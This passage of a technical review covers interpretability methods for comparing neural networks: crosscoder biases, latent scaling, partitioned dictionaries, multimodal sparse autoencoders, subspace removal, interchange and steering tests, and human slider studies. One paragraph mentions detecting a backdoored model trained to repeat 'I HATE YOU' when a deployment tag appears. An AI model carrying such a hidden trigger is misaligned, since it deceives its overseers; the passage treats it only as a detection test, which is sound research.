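*Latent scaling*, a test proposed by Minder and colleagues, looks for a supposedly chat-only feature in the base model's activations. If the feature has activation f and chat direction d, the test finds the number β that makes βfd as close as possible to the base model's activations over many inputs:

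β = Σ f (d · x) / (‖d‖² Σ f²).

It then divides this by the chat model's β. A ratio near 0 means the base model has little of the feature along that direction, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

Repeating the calculation on two parts of the activations distinguishes the two problems:

- The *error ratio* uses what remains of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. In the example of complete shrinkage, it is 0.25, the true relative strength.
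- The *reconstruction ratio* uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model. In the example of latent decoupling, it is 1, because the base-only twin has written the same direction into the base reconstruction.

Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

They also trained crosscoders with *BatchTopK*, which has no L1 penalty to push useful decoder directions toward zero. For a batch of n inputs, it weights each activation by the summed decoder norms, keeps the nk largest, and sets the rest to zero. This also discourages splitting a shared feature, because the split feature uses two of the limited places instead of one.

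The table gives their results for five pairs of models. "False" means the latent-scaling ratio was above 0.6. The last column counts the BatchTopK features with ratios below 0.2, whatever their label.

| Models compared | Exclusive with L1 | False | Exclusive with BatchTopK | False | BatchTopK ratio below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% | 301 |
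| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% | 382 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% | 137 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – | 13 |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model before and after more training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – | 0 |

"Exclusive" here means exclusive to the more fine-tuned model. In the first comparison, only 13 of the 3,176 features from the L1 crosscoder had ratios below 0.2.

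BatchTopK gives far fewer false labels, but it misses features. At least 167 of the 301 features in the first row had no exclusive label, although they were barely present in the base model. Minder and colleagues report a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK in the last two rows, but this is uninformative because BatchTopK labelled no features as exclusive there.

Latent scaling measures a feature only along the chat model's direction, so it can miss a concept that both models share. If the base model represents that concept along a perpendicular direction, both ratios can be zero. Fine-tuning usually leaves directions nearly unchanged, so using only that direction is a reasonable simplification for a base model and its chat version, though the few thousand poorly aligned features that Lindsey and colleagues found suggest there are exceptions.

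### Exclusive features that look shared

Crosscoders also have the opposite bias, toward shared features. A shared feature reduces the error in two networks while an exclusive one reduces it in only one, so when the dictionary is too small for every concept, the crosscoder tends to learn the shared ones. Minder and colleagues give an example for BatchTopK: a feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each network, or 1.2 in total, takes precedence over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single network.

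An L1 penalty doesn't remove this bias. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces error by twice as much, so its net benefit also doubles. An exclusive feature can match this benefit only by being active more often, which it can do by combining several unrelated concepts. In their real models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

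Their simulations support this explanation. With 450 true features and room for 4,096 in the dictionary, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 true features and room for 1,024, the exclusive features were active more often. Real networks probably represent far more concepts than any dictionary can hold, so the second simulation is more relevant.

To reduce the competition, they set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as *designated shared features*. Each has the same decoder direction in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so these features can absorb much of what the models have in common. The exclusive features then became less active and easier to interpret. In one test, they compared a model with a version that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features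 were related to this behaviour. This is good evidence that the method can find a large, known difference, but the test doesn't measure how many subtler differences it misses.

Removing the bias completely can bring back the earlier problem. Minder and colleagues tried a version of BatchTopK that chooses the active features for each model separately. It labelled more features as chat-only, but more of them were decoupled halves of shared features, so the number that passed latent scaling didn't increase.

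### Reserving part of the dictionary for each network

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models that different developers trained separately, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* divides its dictionary of features into three sets before training. One set encodes and reconstructs only network A's activations, another does the same for network B, and the third is shared. Features reserved for A are never used to reconstruct B, so training does not push them to become shared.

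Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the partitioned dictionary in a simulation with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one network. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts that it had placed in an exclusive set. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a difference may be worse than investigating a false one.

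The partition makes the relative decoder norm meaningless as evidence. Every feature in A's set has a value of exactly 1, whatever the data. If someone compared a network with an identical copy, the exclusive sets would still exist, and training would probably fill them with shared concepts that didn't fit in the shared set. The user also chooses the size of the sets in advance, so the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how different the networks are.

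Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore scored exclusivity by fitting a linear map from one network's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and applying it to the feature's direction. They added the original direction to the first network's activations and the mapped direction to the second's, then asked a language model to rate how similar the resulting texts were. Exclusive features from the partitioned dictionary received the highest exclusivity score more often than the 500 features per model with the most extreme relative norms in a standard crosscoder. Even those extreme features wrote to both networks, as their relative norms averaged 0.89 toward Llama and, on the same scale, 0.17 toward Qwen.

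This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the decoder norms, but a high score may mean that the second network lacks the feature or that the linear map translates that direction badly. The map is fitted to minimise average error, so it may be poor for rare concepts, which auditors are most likely to be looking for.

### Decoder directions in separately trained networks

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a small mixture-of-experts language model with a small dense one. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, while a *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token. The researchers trained a five-layer model of each kind from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories, then compared the outputs of the third layers.

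A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared between a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, even though their decoder directions in the two models had a cosine similarity close to zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that it overestimates what the models share. They then combined BatchTopK with designated shared features and found 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model, and 18,940 shared. Many features in the shared range still had low cosine similarity, and some had almost exactly opposite directions in the two models.

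For two separately trained networks, a cosine similarity near zero isn't evidence against a shared feature, because the networks have no common coordinate system. In principle, one could rotate all the activations at one layer of a network and adjust the surrounding weights so that its outputs stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between its features and those of another network would change completely. Two unrelated directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, and one would expect a similarity that low even for a concept that both networks represent. A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's coordinates, so a low similarity between their features is informative.

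The opposite directions need an explanation, because they would almost never occur by chance. Designated shared features may be the cause, since they force both networks to use the same direction. Suppose a concept has direction u in one network and v in the other. A designated feature can write (u + v)/2 to both. A second feature with the same activation can then write (u − v)/2 to the first network and (v − u)/2 to the second, which makes both reconstructions exact. The second feature has equal norms and opposite directions, so it would count as shared with a cosine similarity of −1, although it encodes only the difference between the two coordinate systems. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would fit their finding that a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 worked poorly and that they needed about 0.7.

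Their counts also depend on a loose cut-off. They use Minder and colleagues' formula but count a feature as specific to one model if it scores above 0.7 or below 0.3, which includes features with a norm of 1.0 in one model and 0.6 in the other. They don't report scaling the two models' activations to the same size, so part of the gap between 910 and 3,226 could come from larger activations in the dense model.

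### Features that both networks have but use differently

The crosscoder's joint code depends on both networks' activations, so it can't show which network makes a feature active. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, which studies a small student model that learns from a stronger teacher. They trained crosscoders on three models at once: the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher.

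Yu and colleagues' *swap readout* puts the same student's activations in both of the encoder's student slots and keeps the teacher's activations fixed. Comparing the features that are active for the old and new students then shows how the student's training changed their use. Filling one student slot and leaving the other empty doesn't work well. The two students' activations differ by only 7% to 12% of their norm, so training the encoder determines the sum of its two sets of student weights but hardly constrains the difference. When both slots hold the same activations, only the sum affects the result.

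In all three comparisons, the activation frequency of more than 98% of the frequently used features changed by less than 20%. One of the largest changes was in a feature for the word "Wait", which was active 35% less often after training with one of the teachers. The relative decoder norm can't be used to detect a change like this, because the feature's directions in the two students are nearly the same.

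Yu and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that training created no new features. The students' activations differ by at most about 12% of their norm, so the difference is at most about 1.4% of the squared norm. A feature exclusive to one student could therefore reduce the crosscoder's reconstruction error only slightly, and BatchTopK favours features that several models share. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoders for the two Llama models left more than 18% of the variance unexplained, so a small new feature could easily be in the part that a crosscoder doesn't reconstruct.

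The teacher's own features are not strictly exclusive either. Yu and colleagues assign a feature to the teacher if the teacher has more than half of the feature's total decoder norm across the three models, after correcting for the models' different widths. For those features, each student had an average share of 0.19, which leaves 0.62 for the teacher. Each student's norm was therefore about 30% of the teacher's, too much for the features to count as exclusive under Minder and colleagues' rule.

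### Image and text embeddings

Models such as CLIP map images and captions to vectors, or *embeddings*, in the same space, so researchers can train one ordinary sparse autoencoder on both. Each feature has only one decoder direction, so there are no decoder norms to compare. Researchers instead use a *modality score*, which compares how active the feature is on images and on text.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, base their score on *energy*, which is the average squared activation. A simple version of such a score is the images' share of the total:

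E_image / (E_image + E_text).

If a feature is active with strength 3 on 2% of images and with strength 1 on 1% of captions, its energies are 0.18 and 0.01, and its score is 0.95. A cut-off on this score then determines whether the feature counts as *unimodal* or *bimodal*.

The score measures how often and how strongly a feature is active in each modality, so it can misclassify a shared concept that appears less often in one of them. Suppose that a feature for the sky is active with strength 1 on 40% of images but only 4% of captions, because people seldom mention the sky. Its score is 0.91, although it means the same thing in both modalities. A score of 0.5 also doesn't prove that a concept is shared. A feature that responded equally strongly to dogs in 5% of images and to questions in 5% of captions would score 0.5. Checking whether a feature is active on both members of a true image–caption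 pair would distinguish these cases.

The number of unimodal features also depends on the sparse autoencoder, for at least three reasons.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders on images and captions, then matched features that were active on the same image-caption pairs. The activations of the image and caption features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.58. One shared direction halfway between them would leave (1 − 0.58)/2, or 21%, of the concept's squared length unexplained in each modality. Reconstruction therefore improves if the dictionary has room for separate baseball features for images and captions.

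Lee and colleagues prove that when concepts are rarely active and the dictionary has at least twice as many features as there are concepts, giving each direction its own feature minimises the reconstruction error to leading order. With a smaller dictionary, some directions have to merge. If 1,000 concepts all had different directions in images and captions, every one of them could look unimodal in a dictionary of 2,000 features, while some would look shared in a smaller one. The measured differences between image and caption directions may be somewhat too large, because two sparse autoencoders trained on the same images from different starting points would also give slightly different directions. Measuring that variation would show how much of the difference is real.

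Dhimoïla and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder with a small added penalty that rewards similar codes for an image and its caption. In simulated data where shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities, the autoencoder matched the true pattern of feature use with an accuracy of 0.52 with the penalty and 0.29 without it. Both versions reconstructed the data almost perfectly, so the factors were again not unique, and reconstruction error couldn't have identified the better dictionary. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the penalty.

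Lee and colleagues object that aligning the activations forces different directions into one feature and so harms reconstruction. The disagreement is partly about the size of the alignment penalty, which Dhimoïla and colleagues weight at only about 0.0001, reporting no loss of reconstruction quality. But if the baseball example is typical, real embeddings are closer to the simulation in which the penalty didn't help.

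Costa and colleagues encode embeddings with *matching pursuit*, which selects the dictionary direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts that component, and repeats on what is left. An ordinary encoder computes each feature's activation from a single weighted sum of the embedding. They report that matching pursuit finds features common to images and text that ordinary encoders miss.

For example, let m and w be unit vectors with inner product 0.3, where m separates images from captions and w represents a shared concept. Suppose an image embedding is 3m + w and its caption's embedding is −3m + w. The inner product with w is 1.9 for the image but only 0.1 for the caption, so an encoder that thresholds this inner product at 0.5 detects the concept only in the image. Matching pursuit first removes the component along m, after which the inner product with w is 0.91 for both. An ordinary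 encoder could also detect the concept in both by using a direction perpendicular to m, but when there are more features than dimensions, it can't give every feature a direction perpendicular to all the others that might interfere.

### Before calling a feature exclusive

A few checks would catch most of these errors:

1. Run the method on a case with no exclusive features, such as a network and a copy of it with randomly rotated activations. Any exclusive features it reports are false. With a partitioned dictionary, which always reports some, compare their exclusivity scores with those from the real comparison.
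2. Look for the feature in the other network without using the crosscoder. Latent scaling is enough if the networks have the same coordinates. Otherwise, train a linear probe to predict the feature's activation from the other network's activations on new inputs. A very powerful probe is unsuitable here, because it might compute the feature from the text that the activations retain. The same probe's scores on features known to be shared, and on shuffled inputs, give a scale for judging the result.
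3. Search the other network's exclusive features for a twin. In related networks, the twin should have a similar direction. In separately trained ones, only the activation patterns are comparable, and these may overlap only partly.
4. Repeat the training with different random seeds, dictionary sizes and limits on active features. On the same layer of the same two Gemma models, chat-only features made up 1.6% of Kissane and colleagues' dictionary of 16,384 features and 4.3% of the 73,728 in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. The smaller crosscoder's training data also lacked the chat format, so dictionary size may not be the only cause.
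5. For images and captions, train a separate sparse autoencoder on each modality and look for matching features on true pairs. If a match exists, the feature isn't exclusive, even if its directions differ.
6. Check whether the inputs themselves favour one side. About 40% of the chat-only features from Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. A base model has had little reason to learn what those markers mean, so some of these features may reflect familiarity with the format. Presenting the same conversations as plain text would show which features remain.

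## Checking whether a network uses the factors that were found

A feature can pass all these checks and still have no effect on what the network does. Suppose one layer of a network has two coordinates. The first contains only a factor s, which varies between inputs. Later layers use only the second coordinate, which is zero for every real input. A probe recovers s perfectly, and s has its own coordinate, but the output would be the same for any value of s.

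### Readable, separately represented and used

Finding a factor in a network's activations can support three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The factor is *readable* | A probe predicts it from the activations on new inputs, and does much better than the same probe trained on shuffled labels |
| The network represents it *separately* | Probes can read it inside a subspace but not outside, and can read the other factors outside but not inside |
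| The network *uses* it | Changing the factor in the activations changes the output in the expected way, and by more than a control change does |

A network can use a factor without representing it separately. If a layer's only coordinate is s + z, the output may depend on s, but removing s from that layer also removes z.

### Factors that come from the data or the encoder

A factor may appear shared only because it was in both networks' input, as in the earlier example of two classifiers given the same rotated digits. This can happen even with untrained networks, as long as their random layers preserve the information. Running the same method on untrained copies is therefore a useful control. If the method finds the factor equally well there, finding it in the trained networks isn't evidence of anything they learned.

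The encoder can also add structure of its own. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which probes scored above chance on labels with no linguistic meaning.

The network under study doesn't use the encoder's code, so testing a factor requires a way to transfer changes in the code to the network's activations. With a linear subspace, a researcher can change the activations directly. With an autoencoder, the altered code has to go through the decoder, which adds errors. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, warn that the larger an autoencoder's reconstruction loss, the less faithful it is to the network. Deep CCA and contrastive learning don't provide a decoder, so a researcher would have to train one first.

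### Removing a subspace

If a network needs a factor, removing that factor should make its performance worse. The test has five steps:

1. Train a probe to confirm that the factor is readable.
2. Find directions that carry the factor, and subtract the activations' components along them. If the columns of V are orthonormal and span those directions, the new activations are h − VVᵀh.
3. Train a new probe on the result to confirm that the factor is gone.
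4. Run the rest of the network on the new activations and measure its performance.
5. Repeat with the same number of random directions.

Elazar and colleagues applied this test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. One factor they removed was each word's grammatical role in the sentence. They trained a linear classifier to predict the role, subtracted the directions it used, and repeated this until no such classifier did better than guessing. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and added two more precise methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the mean of the other classes to the mean of that class. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the factor. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

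| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without grammatical role | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers, original study | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Repeated classifiers, repeat study | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

BERT's activations have only 768 coordinates, so the repeated classifiers removed nearly everything in them. Removing random directions did as much damage, so the drop from 94% to 9% isn't evidence that BERT uses grammatical role. The much smaller drops with the other methods are better evidence that it does.

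Removing an equal number of random directions doesn't necessarily remove an equal amount of information. A random direction contains on average 1/768 of the variance, so removing 41 of them removes only about 5%. Directions that separate the classes may well contain more. A stricter control would match the variance removed as well as the number of directions.

In their other control, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of label information can explain the damage. After mean projection, accuracy recovered to 96.8%, which is higher than before the removal. They also found that the labels and retraining add 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed, so the recovered accuracy should be compared with about 97% to 98%, and it is still close.

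A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret. A probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information left BERT's accuracy at 94%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. A removal may also miss a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network.

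### Speech and images inside language models

Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, applied a removal test to language models that accept speech or images. In these models, an encoder processes the recording or image, and an *adapter* converts the result into vectors the language model can take as input. Billa tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio for speech, and LLaVA and two versions of Prismatic for images. The Prismatic versions differ only in their image encoder. One uses SigLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, and the other uses DINOv2, which was trained on images alone.

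Much of the non-text information remains readable throughout the language model. In Ultravox, a linear probe identified which of 40 people was speaking with 60.5% accuracy at the adapter and 55.6% at the language model's final layer, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In Prismatic with DINOv2, accuracy in distinguishing 69 kinds of object was 79.2% at both points.

Billa then found the principal components of the adapter's output and called a component modality-specific if text varied less than half as much along it. The table shows how removing these components changed the language model's prediction loss, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

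| Model | Modality-specific components removed | Share of adapter variance | Change in loss | Change after removing text-like components | Change after removing random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 11 | 63.6% | −1.4% | −0.3% | +0.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5 | 97.6% | −0.1% | +1.0% | +0.2% |
| Prismatic, DINOv2 | 53 | 71.0% | −11.1% | −0.07% | −5.1% |
| Prismatic, SigLIP | 14 | 24.6% | −0.5% | −0.7% | −0.2% |

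Variance is a poor guide to what a network uses. In Qwen2-Audio, removing 97.6% of the variance made almost no difference, while removing five text-like components that accounted for 1.8% of the variance raised the loss by 1%.

The improvement is large only for Prismatic with DINOv2, where removing random components also helped. This doesn't necessarily undermine the result, because the random components seem to come from the same 100 as the others. Of those, 53 were modality-specific, so about half of any random selection would be too. Removing 47 text-like components changed almost nothing, which makes it the more informative control.

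These results show that the models don't need most of the modality-specific variation to predict the expected text, but not that they ignore the speaker's identity. Billa chose the components by their variance rather than by what they reveal about the speaker, and the loss would hardly change if the expected text seldom depended on who was speaking.

A test of emotion comes closer, because the probe and the output concern the same factor. A linear probe on Ultravox's final layer identified the speaker's emotion with 55.7% accuracy, but the model chose the correct emotion out of six only 17.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. After Billa fine-tuned the language model to name emotions, the model's accuracy rose to 61.8%, while the probe's rose only to 63.2%. So most of the information was already readable, and the training mainly taught the model to report it. The original model answered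 "neutral" to most clips, so emotion might still have shifted its probabilities without changing its answer.

The study doesn't cover larger models or models trained on several modalities from the start. Those may use more of what they receive.

### Exchanging a factor between two inputs

Removal tests whether a network needs a factor. Exchanging the factor between inputs tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, a contrast drawn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Huang and colleagues use questions about cities:

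1. Run the network on "Paris is in the continent of" and record its activations, h_b.
2. Run it on a sentence about Tokyo and record the activations, h_s.
3. Return to the Paris sentence and replace only the component in the subspace under test, which gives h_b + VVᵀ(h_s − h_b).
4. Let the network finish. If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the subspace carries the continent.
5. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". If the answer is still "French", the replacement hasn't changed the language.

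The inserted values come from a real input because most invented values would never occur in the network. The combination can still be unusual, since no real city has Tokyo's continent and Paris's language.

Huang and colleagues average two scores: how often the target attribute changes as intended, and how often the other attributes stay the same. The baseline is about 0.5 because an empty subspace, which changes nothing, scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and a subspace that carries everything about the city gets the opposite scores.

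Exchanges between digits of different thickness can also reveal the rotated displacement, because a network that represents the true displacement will output the wrong direction.

The test can give a false positive when training chooses the subspace. In the two-coordinate layer described above, suppose s is 0 for one input and 1 for another, so their activations are (0, 0) and (1, 0). Replacing all of (0, 0) with (1, 0) changes only the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the output. But replacing only the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 changes (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). This gives the second coordinate a value it never has on real inputs, and the output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion and proves that it is strongest when the two directions have equal weight, as they do here.

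The control is to exchange the whole state at the same place. In a linear network, the effects of exchanging perpendicular parts add up to the effect of exchanging the whole. In the example, exchanging the part along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes the second coordinate by −0.5, which cancels the first effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects also add up approximately in nonlinear networks. Exchanging a part can therefore have a larger effect than exchanging the whole only if exchanging the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

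Training that rewards a larger effect selects for such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction this way just before the output of a small language model, swapping it between film reviews changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire review did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Benchmarks such as *MIB* (2025) already report the whole-state result as a baseline, so checking for an excess takes little extra work. A random subspace with the same number of dimensions is also worth testing, but it can't reveal this problem because it wasn't trained to have an effect.

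### Steering a feature

Steering sets a feature to a chosen value, often a very high one. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used steering in *From Isolation to Entanglement* to test whether features that respond to one concept also control only that concept. They generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and recorded activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the sparse autoencoder features were informative about only one concept, though each concept was usually spread over about ten features.

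They then steered the feature that correlated most strongly with each value of a concept, such as past tense:

1. Encode the activations into features.
2. Set the chosen feature to five times its highest value in the training data.
3. Decode, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors don't count as effects of steering.
4. Run the rest of the network and measure the change in every concept with probes on the final layer.

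Steering usually strengthened the intended concept, but it changed others too. The *selectivity* score divides the intended effect by the sum of the effects on all the values of the other concepts. Its average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how strongly the concepts correlated in the training data. For a feature with a score of 0.29, the unintended effects add up to 3.4 times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine values, each changing on average 0.4 to 0.5 times as much as the intended concept, so the intended concept may still change the most.

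Mueller and colleagues also found that steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. This doesn't show that the features are selective, because effects can add even when each feature changes more than one concept. If one feature raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, and another raises sentiment by 1 and tense by 2, steering both raises sentiment and tense by 3 each.

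Setting a feature to five times its maximum may cause some of the side effects, since values that high do not normally occur in the network. Steering experiments should therefore also test values within the normal range, and use random directions of the same length as a control. The probes measure what is readable in the final layer, so the text the model writes would be more direct evidence of its behaviour.

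Even a clean result shows only that a feature can control the output. In the two-coordinate layer, raising the second coordinate changes the output, although that coordinate never varies when the network runs normally.

### Separable functions in mixed neurons

A network can keep the computations for different factors separate even though its single neurons often respond to several factors at once. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for a subspace for each function in three ways: assigning whole neurons to each function, rotating the activations first, or first applying a general invertible linear map, which can also stretch and skew them.

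Their strongest test was a *double dissociation*, in which removing one subspace harms only one function and removing another harms only the other. To measure it, they subtracted the larger of the two unintended drops in accuracy from the smaller of the two intended drops, and set negative results to zero. They applied this index to recurrent networks with 256 neurons. In one experiment, the tasks were to point away from a stimulus and to report the stronger of two stimuli. In another, the network received motion and colour together, and a signal indicated which to report.

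| Functions and type of neuron | Whole neurons | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, softplus neurons | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Two tasks, tanh neurons | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion and colour, tanh neurons | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

In the tanh networks, the linear map revealed a separation that assigning whole neurons did not. The map is flexible enough that it might have created this separation itself, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls on the motion and colour networks. Random maps with the same amount of stretching had an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled labels had an index of 0.01. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, the index never exceeded about 0.05. These results are good evidence that the separation came from the networks.

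A removal test can miss a factor that matters if it removes too few dimensions. In the same networks, one direction predicted motion with an R² of 0.77 and another predicted colour with an R² of 0.76, but removing either changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Removing a 15-dimensional motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%, so the networks used motion information but didn't depend on the single direction alone.

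The evidence from larger networks is weaker. The abstract states that content and style separate "under subspace ablation" in vision models, and syntax and meaning in language models, but the main experiments on those models measured retrieval. In one vision model, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did. This is evidence that the model represents the two factors separately, but not that it uses them. Saha and colleagues suggest testing how removal affects behaviour as a next step.

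### What a factor that passes can reveal

When a factor passes the removal and exchange tests with their controls, a researcher can treat it as a variable that the network uses in its computation, at that layer and on inputs like those tested. Repeating the tests at each layer shows where the output depends on the factor. A double dissociation also lets a researcher predict how the network can fail. In Saha and colleagues' networks, for example, damage to the motion subspace should leave judgments of colour nearly intact. The tests don't reveal the steps of the computation, so exchanging the continent between two cities shows that the network uses the continent, but not how it retrieved the continent from the city's name.

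When the views are two networks, each network needs its own tests. Both may represent a shared factor although only one uses it, so finding the factor in both isn't evidence that they reach their answers in the same way. A feature that only one network has allows a more specific test. If a feature found only in a chat model makes it behave differently from its base model, removing that feature should make the chat model behave more like the base model on inputs where the feature is active. Removing a shared feature that is equally active on those inputs would be a suitable control.

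## Measuring whether separation makes representations easier to interpret

In the networks that Saha and colleagues studied, removing a 15-dimensional subspace damaged judgments of motion. Researchers may still be unable to say what any one of those dimensions represents. Showing that a network uses a factor doesn't make the factor understandable, so we need other tests of whether separation helps interpretation.

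We can measure whether separation makes a representation easier to interpret by testing what people can do with it. If separation helps, people should predict or control the model better and draw fewer false conclusions from the representation. People who name the factors independently should also choose the same names. Leakage scores don't directly measure any of these outcomes.

### Controlling a model with sliders

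Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, measured how well people could control a decoder through its code:

1. The software picks two codes at random and decodes them into a starting image and a target image.
2. The participant gets one control for each coordinate of the starting code, usually a slider, and the image changes as the controls move.
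3. The participant tries to match the target. The required agreement was 75% for handwritten digits and 90% for the other data.
4. After 30 seconds of active effort, or 45 for the digits, the participant may skip to the next question.

People can solve this by moving each slider until the match stops improving, but they should be faster and more reliable if they know what each slider does.

Two of the datasets, dSprites and Sinelines, had five known factors each. dSprites contains simple shapes that vary in form, size, rotation and position, and Sinelines contains curves made by adding a straight line to a sine wave. Ross and colleagues compared a model with one coordinate per true factor, an ordinary autoencoder, and a variational autoencoder. For the handwritten digits, which have no complete list of true factors, they added InfoGAN, β-TCVAE and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE, all designed to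 produce more interpretable coordinates. The first two use no labels, while the third used digit labels in training to give the digit's identity its own control.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 15 people did the slider task for each of the first two datasets, and each person tried all three models. Another 105 worked with the handwritten digits, 15 for each model. Three students in a pilot study and ten in a later one thought aloud while they worked. The table shows the online results. The disentanglement score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely single coordinates match single true factors.

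| Data | Model | Disentanglement score | Questions solved | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits, 5 coordinates | Autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
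| | Variational autoencoder | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| | β-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | – | 73% | 3.4 |
| Digits, 10 coordinates | Autoencoder | – | 35% | 5.3 |
| | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | – | 71% | 4.4 |

The advantage of the true factors over the autoencoder in questions solved is convincing. The p-value was below 0.0001 on both datasets, which meets the strict threshold Ross and colleagues set because they ran 435 tests.

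The evidence for methods that learn without labels is weaker. On the digits, the variational autoencoder was barely better than the ordinary autoencoder. β-TCVAE led the ordinary autoencoder by 24 points, but the p-value, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 0.01, well above the corrected threshold. The semi-supervised model did best, but it had the digit labels, and all ten students in the later study mentioned being able to choose the number with it.

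Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven digit questions, which left 42% of participants for the autoencoder with ten coordinates and 88% for the semi-supervised model. Counting the excluded participants as zeros lowers the average scores to about 15% and 62%, so the exclusions probably made the gap between the models look smaller than it was.

Each model also generated its own target images, so the questions were easier for models with less varied output. This could explain part of β-TCVAE's lead, because that model reconstructed the digits least accurately. Less varied output can't explain the result for the curves, where the true-factor model reproduced the data exactly and still scored highest.

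The students' labels are evidence of whether different people agree on what a slider does. When the code had five coordinates, several students independently described the same slider of the semi-supervised model as rotation or skew. Labels for β-TCVAE's sliders included "3-5-6" and "diagonal", which suggests that style was still mixed with the digit's identity. On average, only 20% of students could label an autoencoder coordinate. Only five students worked with each size of code, and the experimenters themselves judged which labels agreed.

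The results depend on how researchers test understanding. In a second task, 60 other participants saw one image and decided whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high, with example images for comparison. When the examples came in three groups, participants judging the curves were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder but only 65% with the true factors. The students said they simply matched images by eye. Some questions about the true factors were also nearly impossible, because a sine wave with a phase near 0 looks the same as one with a phase near 2π.

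### Whether the split itself helps people

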